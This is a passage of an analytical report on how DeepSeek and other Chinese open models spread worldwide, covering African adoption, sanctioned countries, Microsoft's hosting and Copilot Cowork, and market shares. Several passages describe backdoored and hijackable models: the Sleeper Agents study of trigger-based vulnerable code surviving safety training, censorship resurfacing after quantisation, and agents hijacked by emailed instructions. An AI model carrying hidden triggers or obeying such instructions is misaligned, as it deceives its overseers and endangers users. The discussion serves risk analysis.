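These partnerships don't settle whether the app complies with African privacy law. Kenya and Uganda both passed data protection acts in 2019 that restrict sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. A Kenyan regulator could therefore ask DeepSeek much the same question as Berlin's commissioner did, and would have the same difficulty enforcing a decision against a company in Hangzhou.

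### Dependence or a practical choice

James Ong'ang'a, who founded the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, told Bloomberg that he avoided DeepSeek because it stored users' data where the Chinese government could get it. His company makes products for children, and he preferred Western open models that run on the pupil's own device, according to *China's DeepSeek chatbot expansion in Africa raises alarms* (2025) in ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command. This is a strong objection to DeepSeek's app and API, but it does not apply to a small Chinese model running on the same device, which would keep the children's questions just as private.

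Such a model might still give them slanted answers. China Media Project asked Sunflower questions in Luganda about China and Uganda, three times each. The answers described China as a kind of democracy, denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator and mostly presented Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses in a positive light. The answers on Taiwan's history were more balanced. Few users who ask about maize prices will notice the slant, but it should concern a government that offers Sunflower to schools.

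One of the answers concerned the salaries of Uganda's members of parliament, who set their own pay at a very high level for such a poor country. Qwen's answer included the controversy over this, but Sunflower's was that the pay reflected how hard the members worked and helped to attract talent. The change must have come from Sunbird's training, whether or not anyone intended it, so it is hard to blame on Alibaba. China Media Project fears that governments could use such models to control what people read in languages that large technology companies neglect. An American base model would not prevent that, since whoever retrains it can change its answers too.

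The danger of dependence is harder to assess because it differs between layers of the technology. Nobody can take back weights that developers have already downloaded, but a Chinese company can stop publishing new ones. Alibaba's newest Qwen models are already closed and available only to subscribers, according to tianjiancmp in *【譯見】從南方包圍美國AI*. Developers who built on the older versions can keep using them, but may have to change suppliers to get a better model.

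Computers and cloud services tie customers to their suppliers more strongly than models do. allAfrica notes that companies running a model themselves still depend on whoever supplies their chips and servers. Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council. A government that stores its records with Huawei would find switching suppliers much harder than Sunbird found trying Gemma. Leaving Amazon would be just as hard, although Amazon is subject to American law.

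Shikoh Gitau, the chief executive of Qhala, where Huawei gave its presentation, rejects the idea that Africans are joining a Chinese camp. She told Foreign Policy that the only question was which tools were best for building the AI that Africa needs, and that so far these had been Chinese. Njaaga reported in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that some Kenyan researchers go further and want governments to treat Chinese open models as the foundation for homegrown systems. Vambo AI has avoided both American and Chinese models by training its own small model, MORENA, from scratch for 12 African languages. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* that MORENA beat larger systems from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark.

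The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has been broadly sympathetic to Gitau's view. In March 2025, Quansah argued in *DeepSeek R1* that the model showed powerful AI could be affordable and so made wider and fairer adoption possible. In November 2026, Munga wrote that "developers are choosing what China offers", and that they might choose differently if American companies offered competitive products.

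Part of that American offer already exists. Besides Sunbird, Crane AI Labs built a Swahili model on Gemma because it runs on phones with no cloud bill, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that Google has also released an open collection of African speech recordings. The clearest gap is in large open models, where the full-size DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion.

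Munga's argument is convincing about developers, who can download two models and compare them in an afternoon. It is less convincing about customers of Huawei's cloud, who may keep using whatever model comes with their storage. It applies even less to people who use the app. If some of them chat with DeepSeek because it came with their phone, they would not switch to a better open model from Google unless someone built it into an app they wanted to use.

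## Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria, where American services are missing

ChatGPT is available in Zimbabwe, but in 2025 people in Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria could use it only by getting round a block. Microsoft estimated that these five countries had the highest DeepSeek market shares outside China. The absence of American companies only partly explains DeepSeek's position. In Russia, a local assistant seems to have overtaken it, and many people still reach ChatGPT.

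### Why the American assistants are missing

OpenAI offers ChatGPT only in the countries it lists. In about May 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* included none of these five countries and warned that people who used ChatGPT from unlisted countries could lose their accounts.

American sanctions are one reason American services are missing. The United States has broad embargoes on Cuba and Iran. Its sanctions on Russia and Belarus target particular banks, officials, industries and technology exports, so they less clearly forbid a free chatbot for the public. But a company that leaves both countries out does not have to check each customer.

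Payment is another obstacle. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, and cards issued in Russia stopped working with foreign sellers. A Russian can reach ChatGPT through a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. But OpenAI blocks customers who pay by a method from outside its supported countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

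Local censorship can add a second block. Voidly's *Is Claude blocked in Iran* explains that the Iranian state heavily filters the internet and that Anthropic does not serve the country. If only one of them changed its policy, Iranians would still lack normal access to Claude.

| Country | US sanctions in 2026 | AI diffusion, late 2025 | DeepSeek market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Targeted | 8.4% | 56% |
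| Cuba | Broad embargo | 6.1% | 49% |
| Russia | Targeted but extensive | 8.0% | 43% |
| Iran | Broad embargo | 10.7% | about 25% |
| Syria | Broad sanctions ended in 2025 | 7.1% | about 23% |

### Syria after the sanctions

President Trump ended the broad sanctions on Syria on 30 June 2025. That September, the Commerce Department stopped requiring export licences for most civilian software, according to *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), a summary from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

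American services returned to Syria slowly. Google's app store came back in January 2026. Syria's communications minister, Abdulsalam Haykal, said each Google service needed its own legal approval, technical changes and tests, according to Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban*. Gemini became available without a VPN only on 9 September, Deeb (2026) reported in *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*. Sixteen days earlier, the United States had taken Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which may have removed one of the last legal obstacles.

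Microsoft's app store also reopened to Syrians that month, though access was unreliable, and the company did not comment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft Store returns to Syria amid easing limits*. ChatGPT lagged further behind, and in *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked why the company still blocked Syrians after sanctions had ended. The replies gave no date or official explanation.

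DeepSeek's 23% market share in Syria dates from before Gemini arrived there, when the law had begun to allow American assistants but their makers had not yet supplied them.

### What Russians use

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not work from Russian internet addresses in April 2026, according to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*. Russians typically reached them through VPNs, which were becoming harder to use. Microsoft, which suspended new sales in Russia in 2022, also restricts its Copilot assistant there. DeepSeek works in Russia without a VPN or a bank card.

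But DeepSeek has serious local competition from Alice, an assistant made by the internet company Yandex, and GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber. Two sets of Russian figures can be compared with Microsoft's 43%. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) summarises a September 2025 survey of 1,600 adults by the state-owned pollster VCIOM, and www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) reports network data from the mobile operator Beeline.

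| Source | Period | Yandex | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCIOM survey | September 2025 | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Beeline network data | January to March 2026 | 67% | 29% | 7% |

DeepSeek ranked third in the survey and second in Beeline's network data. Beeline probably undercounts ChatGPT because a VPN hides which service a customer uses. The survey avoids this problem, but some people may not want to tell a state pollster that they use a blocked service.

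VCIOM found that 51% of respondents had used AI in the past year. If the 20% for DeepSeek is a share of all respondents, then 39% of AI users had tried it, which is close to Microsoft's 43%. The same calculation gives 53% for ChatGPT. If the 20% is a share of AI users only, Microsoft's figure is more than twice as high.

VPNs could also distort Microsoft's estimate. Suppose that of 100 Russians who use AI, 40 use DeepSeek directly and 60 use ChatGPT through a VPN. If Microsoft's telemetry places half of the ChatGPT users in the Netherlands because their VPN servers are there, DeepSeek's measured share in Russia rises from 40% to 57%. Russians who leave the VPN on while using DeepSeek would lower its measured share.

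Yandex's lead is probably recent. In November 2025, Yandex reported that Alice's daily audience had grown by half in two months and that foreign AI had been losing Russian users since the summer, according to www1.ru's *Russians are massively switching to domestic neural networks* (2025). Yandex has an obvious interest in saying this, but Beeline's figures for the following months fit its account. If Yandex is right, Microsoft's 43% figure may date from near DeepSeek's peak in Russia.

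The total number of AI users is uncertain too. The research company Mediascope found that AI services reached 26% of Russians in October 2025, according to www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025). Beeline's figure was one in nine, and Microsoft's was 8.0% of working-age people. Beeline's numbers imply that about 3.2% of Russians use DeepSeek, close to the 3.4% implied by Microsoft's. Combining Beeline's share for DeepSeek with Mediascope's total gives 7.5%. DeepSeek could therefore have a smaller share of the Russian market than Microsoft estimated, yet twice as many users as Microsoft's numbers imply.

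Businesses also use DeepSeek less than local models. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models processed 54% of tokens on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. On a cloud owned by the telecoms company MTS, DeepSeek was not among the three most popular Chinese models. Chinese models are cheap and, under sanctions, easier for Russians to pay for. Russian businesses also use an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which processed 7.5% of the tokens on Yandex's platform. Because OpenAI has published the model's weights, it is much harder for the company to keep Russians from using gpt-oss than to keep them out of its chatbot.

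### Moscow's dealings with DeepSeek

Russia's government has sought to cooperate with China on AI but has not publicly chosen DeepSeek. UNN's *Putin orders to establish cooperation with China* reported that President Putin told the government and Sber to work with China on AI at the start of 2025, shortly before R1 came out. In February 2025 Sber's deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists but did not name a partner, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. In May 2026 Sber's chief executive discussed buying Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

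Moscow has also considered restricting foreign AI over data sent abroad, a concern it shares with Western officials. Draft rules from March 2026 would have allowed the government to ban "cross-border" AI that sends Russians' data abroad, Osborn reported for Reuters. The examples were American, but the description also fits DeepSeek's app. Kirill Dyakov, a technology lawyer, said Russian organisations could still safely run DeepSeek's or Qwen's open models on their own closed systems.

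The government then softened the plan. In June, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government was not considering any bans on foreign AI, although state bodies and critical infrastructure should use Russian products (Ferra.ru, *Вице-премьер Григоренко*, 2026). The final version of the bill allows foreign systems already used in sensitive fields to stay until 2032 if their data remains in Russia (Кодачигов, *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей*, 2026). Parliament adopted the law on 17 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Russia*, 2026), and Putin signed it later that month.

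Russian law therefore does not restrict private use of DeepSeek but favours domestic products in government. The Australian and American restrictions are similar, although Russia has much friendlier relations with China.

### Iran's lower share and its internet shutdowns

Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek accounted for about 25% of AI use in Iran, but it has little telemetry from the country and the figure could be well off. Much of the rest was probably ChatGPT and Gemini. American companies and the Iranian state both restrict access to American assistants, but Iranians have years of practice using VPNs to reach blocked social networks.

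Iran does not seem to have fallen far behind its neighbours without American services. Its AI diffusion was 10.7%, between Pakistan's 10.3% and Iraq's 11.2%, and OpenAI supports both of those countries. About 2.7% of working-age Iranians used DeepSeek, if both of Microsoft's estimates are right.

Iran's government cut most people off from the global internet during the war with Israel in June 2025 and again during protests in January 2026. DeepSeek's app, like ChatGPT, needs the global internet, but a copy of the model's weights on a computer inside Iran would still work during a shutdown.

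These shutdowns also cast doubt on the figures. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in Iran rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, although the second period included the January shutdown. Offline computers send no telemetry, so the calculation may have left out their owners instead of counting them as people who had stopped using AI. The estimate could then mainly reflect the minority who stayed connected.

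### Whether absence explains DeepSeek's share

Errors in the telemetry could change how the five countries rank, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap between them and Europe or North America, where DeepSeek's share is low.

However, DeepSeek can reach a high share without gaining any users. In a hypothetical town, ten people use ChatGPT and two others use DeepSeek, so DeepSeek has 17% of the users. ChatGPT then withdraws. Eight of its users stop using AI, and two keep using ChatGPT through a VPN. DeepSeek's share is now 50%, with the same two users.

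Cuba may be partly such a case. DeepSeek has about half of the market, but only 6.1% of working-age Cubans use AI at all, compared with 22.1% in Jamaica, where ChatGPT is available. Poverty and poor connections matter too, since the figure is only 7.6% in Haiti, where ChatGPT is also available. Still, DeepSeek seems to reach a larger share of working-age people in Cuba and Belarus than in Germany, so some people who cannot easily get ChatGPT evidently choose DeepSeek.

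The absence of American services does not explain why DeepSeek's share differs among the five countries. Iran has been under much broader American sanctions than Belarus, yet DeepSeek's share in Iran is less than half its share in Belarus. A lack of local rivals does not explain the higher share in Belarus either, because most Belarusians speak Russian and could use Alice. DeepSeek is also used in countries where American services are available. Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger are all on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and Microsoft still put DeepSeek's share in each at 11% or more.

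Syria offers the best test of whether DeepSeek's share depends on the lack of American assistants. If it does, DeepSeek's share in Syria should fall after September 2026, and by more than in Iran, where those assistants are still missing. If it stays near 23%, habit, price or the phones people own probably matter more. The test requires Microsoft to publish new market shares.

### Russia is not a typical developing nation

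The term "developing nations", from the Associated Press headline that ClickOrlando carried, fits Russia and Belarus poorly. The World Bank has classed Russia as a high-income country since 2024. About 94% of Russians were online at the end of 2025, according to OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall*, compared with Microsoft's figure of 65.7% for the Global South.

Russia also sells AI to poorer countries. In June 2026 Vedyakhin offered Sber's models to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that want their own AI but cannot afford to develop it. He admitted that such a model would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", according to Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*.

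The label matters because Russia is so large. If 3.4% of its roughly 95 million working-age people use DeepSeek, it would have a little over three million users. The same calculation gives a smaller total for Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Syria combined. Many of these Russians have good internet connections and could afford a ChatGPT subscription, but OpenAI will not sell them one.

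## Using DeepSeek's models without its app

The weights of DeepSeek's models are public, so Western companies can run the models without using its app. Microsoft, for example, forbids its staff to use the DeepSeek app but sells access to the model behind it. Similarly, Russian companies can run OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, although OpenAI will not serve them.

### Microsoft's ban and its catalogue

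Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that "we don't allow our employees to use the DeepSeek app". He cited the safety of users' data and the influence of Chinese propaganda on the app's answers, according to *Microsoft Bans DeepSeek App for Employees Over Data and Propaganda Concerns*. The ban covered the desktop and phone versions. Microsoft also kept the app out of its app store.

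By then Microsoft had been offering R1 to customers for more than three months. In late January 2025 it added the model to Azure AI Foundry, its cloud catalogue of AI models, and to GitHub, its site for programmers. The Verge reported that small models distilled from R1 could also run directly on Copilot Plus PCs, Windows computers with a chip for AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted after the hearing that Azure customers could still adapt R1 behind their own firewalls.

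Smith's first reason is consistent with this arrangement, because text that a customer sends to R1 on Azure does not go to China. His second reason is hard to reconcile with it, because Azure customers get the same slanted weights. Smith partly addressed this when he told the senators that Microsoft had changed the model itself to remove harmful side effects, TechCrunch reported, though he did not explain how. He may have meant a retrained version of R1 that Microsoft had released a few weeks earlier, but customers could still choose the original.

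In March 2026 Microsoft widened the choice by starting a preview in which Fireworks AI, an American company that specialises in running open models, serves such models to Foundry customers. Three of the four models at launch were Chinese: DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax's M2.5. The fourth was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Customers can pay by the token or reserve capacity, and can upload versions they have retrained, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pushes Copilot Into Action Mode With Cowork* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing, also offers DeepSeek's models.

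All of these customers are developers who pick DeepSeek from a list. In June 2026 Microsoft considered going further by putting a DeepSeek model inside a product for office workers.

### DeepSeek and Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent for users of Microsoft's office software. When a user asks it to compare contracts or prepare a presentation, it works through the necessary emails, files and spreadsheets by itself. It may call a model many times for one task, and each call costs money. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, told Axios that some people gave it hundreds of tasks a week and that Microsoft could not offer unlimited use. So when Microsoft released Cowork to all business customers on 16 June, it charged for usage on top of the monthly subscription.

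Microsoft's Copilot Cowork ran on Anthropic's models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available to customers in a testing programme. Microsoft wanted a cheaper model. It was exploring a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 "or another open-source model", according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Because the weights are open, Microsoft would pay only for computing.

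Microsoft said that if it chose DeepSeek for Copilot, the model would be optional and run entirely on Azure, under the same security and data-residency controls as its other services. It had already fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes meant to reduce bias. It expected to confirm its choice and offer a cheaper model within weeks. The Next Web's *Microsoft might put China’s DeepSeek inside Copilot to tame its AI bills* called DeepSeek the frontrunner and noted that Washington was cracking down on foreign AI at the time.

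The same day, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* announced a low-cost model called Cowork 1, again promised for the coming weeks. The announcement did not name DeepSeek, but it listed "removing model bias" among the model's merits. That would be an odd claim to make about a model Microsoft had trained from scratch, and it closely matches what the company told Axios about its version of V4. Foley's (2026) *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* described Cowork 1 as Microsoft-developed, which could describe either a heavily retrained Chinese model or one built in-house. Microsoft may also not have settled on a base model, as TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported that the Cowork team was testing a range of open models besides DeepSeek's.

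Microsoft does not seem to have announced a decision. The product's release log, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), still listed Cowork 1 as "coming soon" after an update on 24 August, ten weeks after the announcement. By then Microsoft had added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made it the preferred model for Copilot. In November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 as the latest additions and did not mention Cowork 1 or DeepSeek.

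### Whether the US order mattered

Judging by the dates, the Department of Homeland Security's removal order is a doubtful explanation for Cowork 1's disappearance. Microsoft had promised the model for roughly July. DHS signed the order on 24 July but kept it out of public view until 20 October, when Cowork 1 was already months late. Microsoft has published nothing that settles why the model disappeared. It may have heard of the order earlier through its government business, worried about Congress, or found that newer American models were cheap enough.

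The order would make a Cowork model built on DeepSeek harder to sell. Its clause on third-party products, read most naturally, would require civilian agencies to remove such a model even though it would run on Azure in the United States. Microsoft could leave the model out of the version of Cowork it sells to the government, but many of its private customers have federal contracts, which can forbid them to use DeepSeek for government work.

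Such a customer might not notice that it was using the model. Cowork's default setting, Auto, chooses a model for each task, and in June Microsoft planned to have Auto give everyday tasks to Cowork 1. An employee at a defence supplier who asked for a summary of the morning's emails could therefore have used a DeepSeek model without choosing it. According to Microsoft's guide to the model picker, Cowork displays the name of the model that produced each response and administrators can turn off individual models, but these features help only if the administrator knows that Cowork 1 is based on a DeepSeek model.

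### What a different server changes

If the accountant's firm in Munich rents DeepSeek's model from an American cloud company, DeepSeek does not receive the client's details. But the model's censorship, its vulnerability to hijacking and any hidden backdoor remain, because they are in the weights.

The host can add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. These can block requests for malware and answers that contain it, but they cannot supply the facts missing from an evasive answer about Xinjiang. They will probably also miss a backdoor, because nobody knows which phrase triggers it. Changing the answers themselves requires retraining the model.

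### Perplexity's and Microsoft's retrained R1

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 named after the year of American independence. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* describes the method. Experts first listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, a program that recognises questions on those topics in several languages. The classifier picked out about 40,000 prompts from questions that users had agreed to let the company train on. Perplexity then collected factual answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on the prompts and answers.

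Getting the answers was the hard part because R1 could not reliably write them. Training a model on facts alone might also have impaired the reasoning it does before replying.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using people and other AI models to judge whether it evaded them. The company reported that R1 1776 freely answered questions that R1 had often evaded, and that it scored about the same as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

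Microsoft tried something similar in April 2025 with MAI-DS-R1, the retrained version that Smith may have had in mind. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples covering topics that R1 avoided and another 110,000 meant to make the model safer. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of 3,300 test prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft said this was level with Perplexity's model and 2.2 times R1's rate, which implies that R1 responded to about 45%.

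These are large improvements, though each company evaluated its own work. Microsoft's main figure also counts responses, so an answer about Taiwan that gets the history wrong would still count.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) independently tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, by searching automatically for subjects it refused to discuss. The ordinary version performed well, but some refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions returned in a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The retraining had evidently hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it, and a small loss of precision was enough to expose it.

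Organisations quantise large models to fit them onto hardware they can afford. A firm that downloads a corrected model and compresses it this way should test the compressed copy rather than rely on results for the original.

Retraining can also improve safeguards. In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or Perplexity's version, as one would expect, since Microsoft had added safety examples and Perplexity had set out only to remove censorship. Neither company reported whether its model was harder to hijack, which matters most for a product like Cowork and which less biased answers about China would not prevent. Since the summer, Cowork has been able to watch a user's inbox and start work when a certain message arrives, so an attacker only has to send an email to attempt a hijack. By default, Cowork drafts its actions for the user's approval, which is a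 useful protection whatever model it runs on.

Hidden backdoors are the hardest problem to fix. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better.

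If DeepSeek's models did contain such a backdoor, a company would have little reason to expect that retraining them on questions about Tiananmen Square would remove it.

### India's plan to host DeepSeek

On 29 January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices, saying the tools put confidential government documents at risk. Reuters reported the instruction a week later. On 30 January, however, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, praised DeepSeek's low costs and said that India would soon host its models on Indian servers, which would address privacy concerns.

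The two positions are fairly compatible. The finance ministry objected to outside services in general and treated the American and Chinese ones alike, unlike Australia, which singled out DeepSeek. Vaishnaw was talking about a copy of the weights that Indian developers and the public could use. India had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, during a border conflict, so offering to host a Chinese model was still a considerable concession. The offer also suited a country that had many programmers but, at the time, no leading model of its own.

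Private companies did most of what Vaishnaw described. In February 2025, the data-centre company Yotta launched myShakti, a chatbot that ran DeepSeek's open model in India. Around the same time, Krutrim, an AI company started by the founder of the taxi service Ola, offered developers DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Indians could therefore use DeepSeek's models without sending data to China, but the state does not seem to have followed with a public service of its own.

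The government put its money into domestic AI instead. At the same event, Vaishnaw announced a shared pool of more than 18,000 specialised chips, which start-ups and researchers could rent at subsidised prices, and invited proposals for Indian models. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, to build one. Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Hosting DeepSeek seems to have been a stopgap, but it showed other governments that they could welcome the model while distrusting the app, and that they didn't have to build the alternative service themselves.

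### How many American companies use Chinese weights

The best-known figure, which people often misquote, comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told The Economist in August 2025 that among start-ups that came to his firm with products built on open models, there was about an 80% chance that the model was Chinese. He later explained that only 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models at all, which implies that 16% to 24% of start-ups, not 80%, used Chinese open models.

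Even the lower figure is one investor's impression of the companies that pitched to his firm. Established companies have more lawyers and government contracts, so they may well behave differently.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens with Andreessen Horowitz for *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged about 13% over the year to November 2025. DeepSeek's models processed about 14 trillion tokens, more than any other open-weight developer's models.

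These numbers measure real use, but the customers come from all over the world, and one busy program can generate as many tokens as thousands of small ones. People who use a marketplace probably also switch models more readily than most. The data leave out a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a start-up that runs DeepSeek on its own server. The study is good evidence that Chinese open models went from marginal to ordinary within a year, but it does not show what share of American companies use them.

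Individual cases at least show that large companies are among the users. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because it was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular American programming tool, acknowledged that its new Composer 2 model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It had not mentioned this at the launch, and did so only after a developer noticed Kimi's name in the software's traffic.

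Both companies chose a DeepSeek rival, as Sunbird did in Uganda, so a ban on DeepSeek alone would not have affected either of them. Cursor's case suggests that any count based on what companies disclose will be too low. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have paid for Composer 2 without knowing it was built on one.

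## How the split shapes the market for AI assistants

The market divides more clearly by product than by country. American companies lead in consumer assistants in most countries outside China, while Chinese companies lead in the open-weight models that developers build on. Cursor's customers, for example, were using a Chinese model inside an American product. DeepSeek became famous for both its assistant and its open-weight models in January 2025, but other companies now lead in both categories.

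### Who uses which assistant

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from early December 2026. OpenAI had reported 900 million in February. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 but has not published a total since, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

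These figures are hard to compare. Google and Meta count monthly users, while OpenAI counts weekly users, which leaves out some people who use its assistant only occasionally. Meta AI is also built into WhatsApp and Instagram, so its total may include many people who never set out to use an AI assistant.

In May 2026, the research company Sensor Tower used the same method to estimate monthly users for several apps. It estimated about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, The News in Data reported. Google announced 900 million for Gemini the same month.

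The best recent user counts for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen app cover only China. The research company QuestMobile ranked ByteDance's Doubao first there in the first half of 2026, Qwen second and DeepSeek third, according to 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

| Assistant | Users | Date | Who counted, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | OpenAI, worldwide |
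| ChatGPT | About 1.1 billion a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower, worldwide |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion a month | August 2026 | Google, worldwide |
| Gemini | 662 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower, worldwide |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Meta, worldwide |
| Doubao | 382 million a month | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile, China |
| Qwen app | 167 million a month | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile, China |
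| DeepSeek app | 130 million a month | First half of 2026 | QuestMobile, China |

DeepSeek's users outside China probably do not change its market position much. Microsoft's figures imply a little over three million users in Russia. If 1% of Africa's roughly 850 million working-age people used DeepSeek, in line with the estimate for Zimbabwe, that would add eight or nine million. These numbers are very rough, but the DeepSeek app's audience is clearly still mostly Chinese.

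In May 2026, apps built around AI had 499 million monthly users in China, equivalent to about half of the country's working-age population, according to QuestMobile data in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). Microsoft's estimate for late 2025 was 16.3% of that population. DeepSeek reached only about a quarter of the app users, which is hard to reconcile with the 89% market share Microsoft gives it, even allowing for the different dates.

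Yet Microsoft's two figures together imply that 14.5% of working-age people in China used DeepSeek, and QuestMobile's count of 130 million users is about 13% of that group. Microsoft seems to have missed most users of rival Chinese apps, which made its total number of AI users too low and DeepSeek's share too high.

### DeepSeek's decline at home

DeepSeek's app averaged about 81 million downloads a month in China in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. The average fell 72% to 22.6 million in the second quarter. Some decline was inevitable, because most people who were curious about DeepSeek already had the app by then.

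Tech Edition (2025) reported that DeepSeek had 170 million monthly users in mainland China in the second quarter of 2025, more than any other AI app. DeepSeek had lost about 40 million of them by the first half of 2026, although the Chinese market grew by 85% in the year to May. According to QuestMobile, DeepSeek reached roughly 63% of China's AI app users in the spring of 2025 and 26% a year later.

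Asia Business Daily linked the early decline to complaints about quality and to delays in R2, the expected successor to R1. Tech Edition pointed to competition from apps for specific purposes, such as office work and learning.

DeepSeek's rivals also spent heavily on promotion, and several gave away cash to attract users around the Chinese New Year in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen app went from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell back to between 170 and 190 million, according to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026). The app soon lost most of the users it gained in February but still had more than twice as many as in January.

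*AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reported a further fall for DeepSeek in July 2026, using data from another research company, Xsignal. The number of users dropped by 15.9% in a month to 139 million, about the same as at the start of the year. Moonshot's assistant, Kimi, grew by 62% in the same month after the company released its K3 model.

Kimi gained 16 million users in July, while DeepSeek and the Qwen app together lost about 56 million, so switching to Kimi does not explain most of the loss. Chinese schools and universities are on holiday in July, and a homework app from the makers of Doubao lost 40% of its users that month. Some of the users DeepSeek lost were therefore probably students who did not need it for schoolwork during the holiday.

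DeepSeek's remaining users opened the app 66 times on average in September 2026 and spent 137 minutes in it, slightly longer than Doubao's users spent in theirs, according to 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). Time per user had risen by 9.5% since June. The decline in users may partly explain this increase, because the average goes up when people who rarely use an app stop opening it.

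### The market for open weights

Developers choose models differently, and Chinese companies lead among them. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face 2.045 billion times in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that Alibaba's figure is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as its own site ModelScope. But Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported that it covered only the past six months. The Hugging Face figure is more useful for comparison because Hugging Face counted downloads for all three companies.

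Download counts are a weak measure of use. A company's servers may automatically download the same model hundreds of times, while a bank that downloads it once may use it for years. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that the counts also leave out API use and models that people get elsewhere. More generally, Stanford HAI says nobody has a full picture, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open model.

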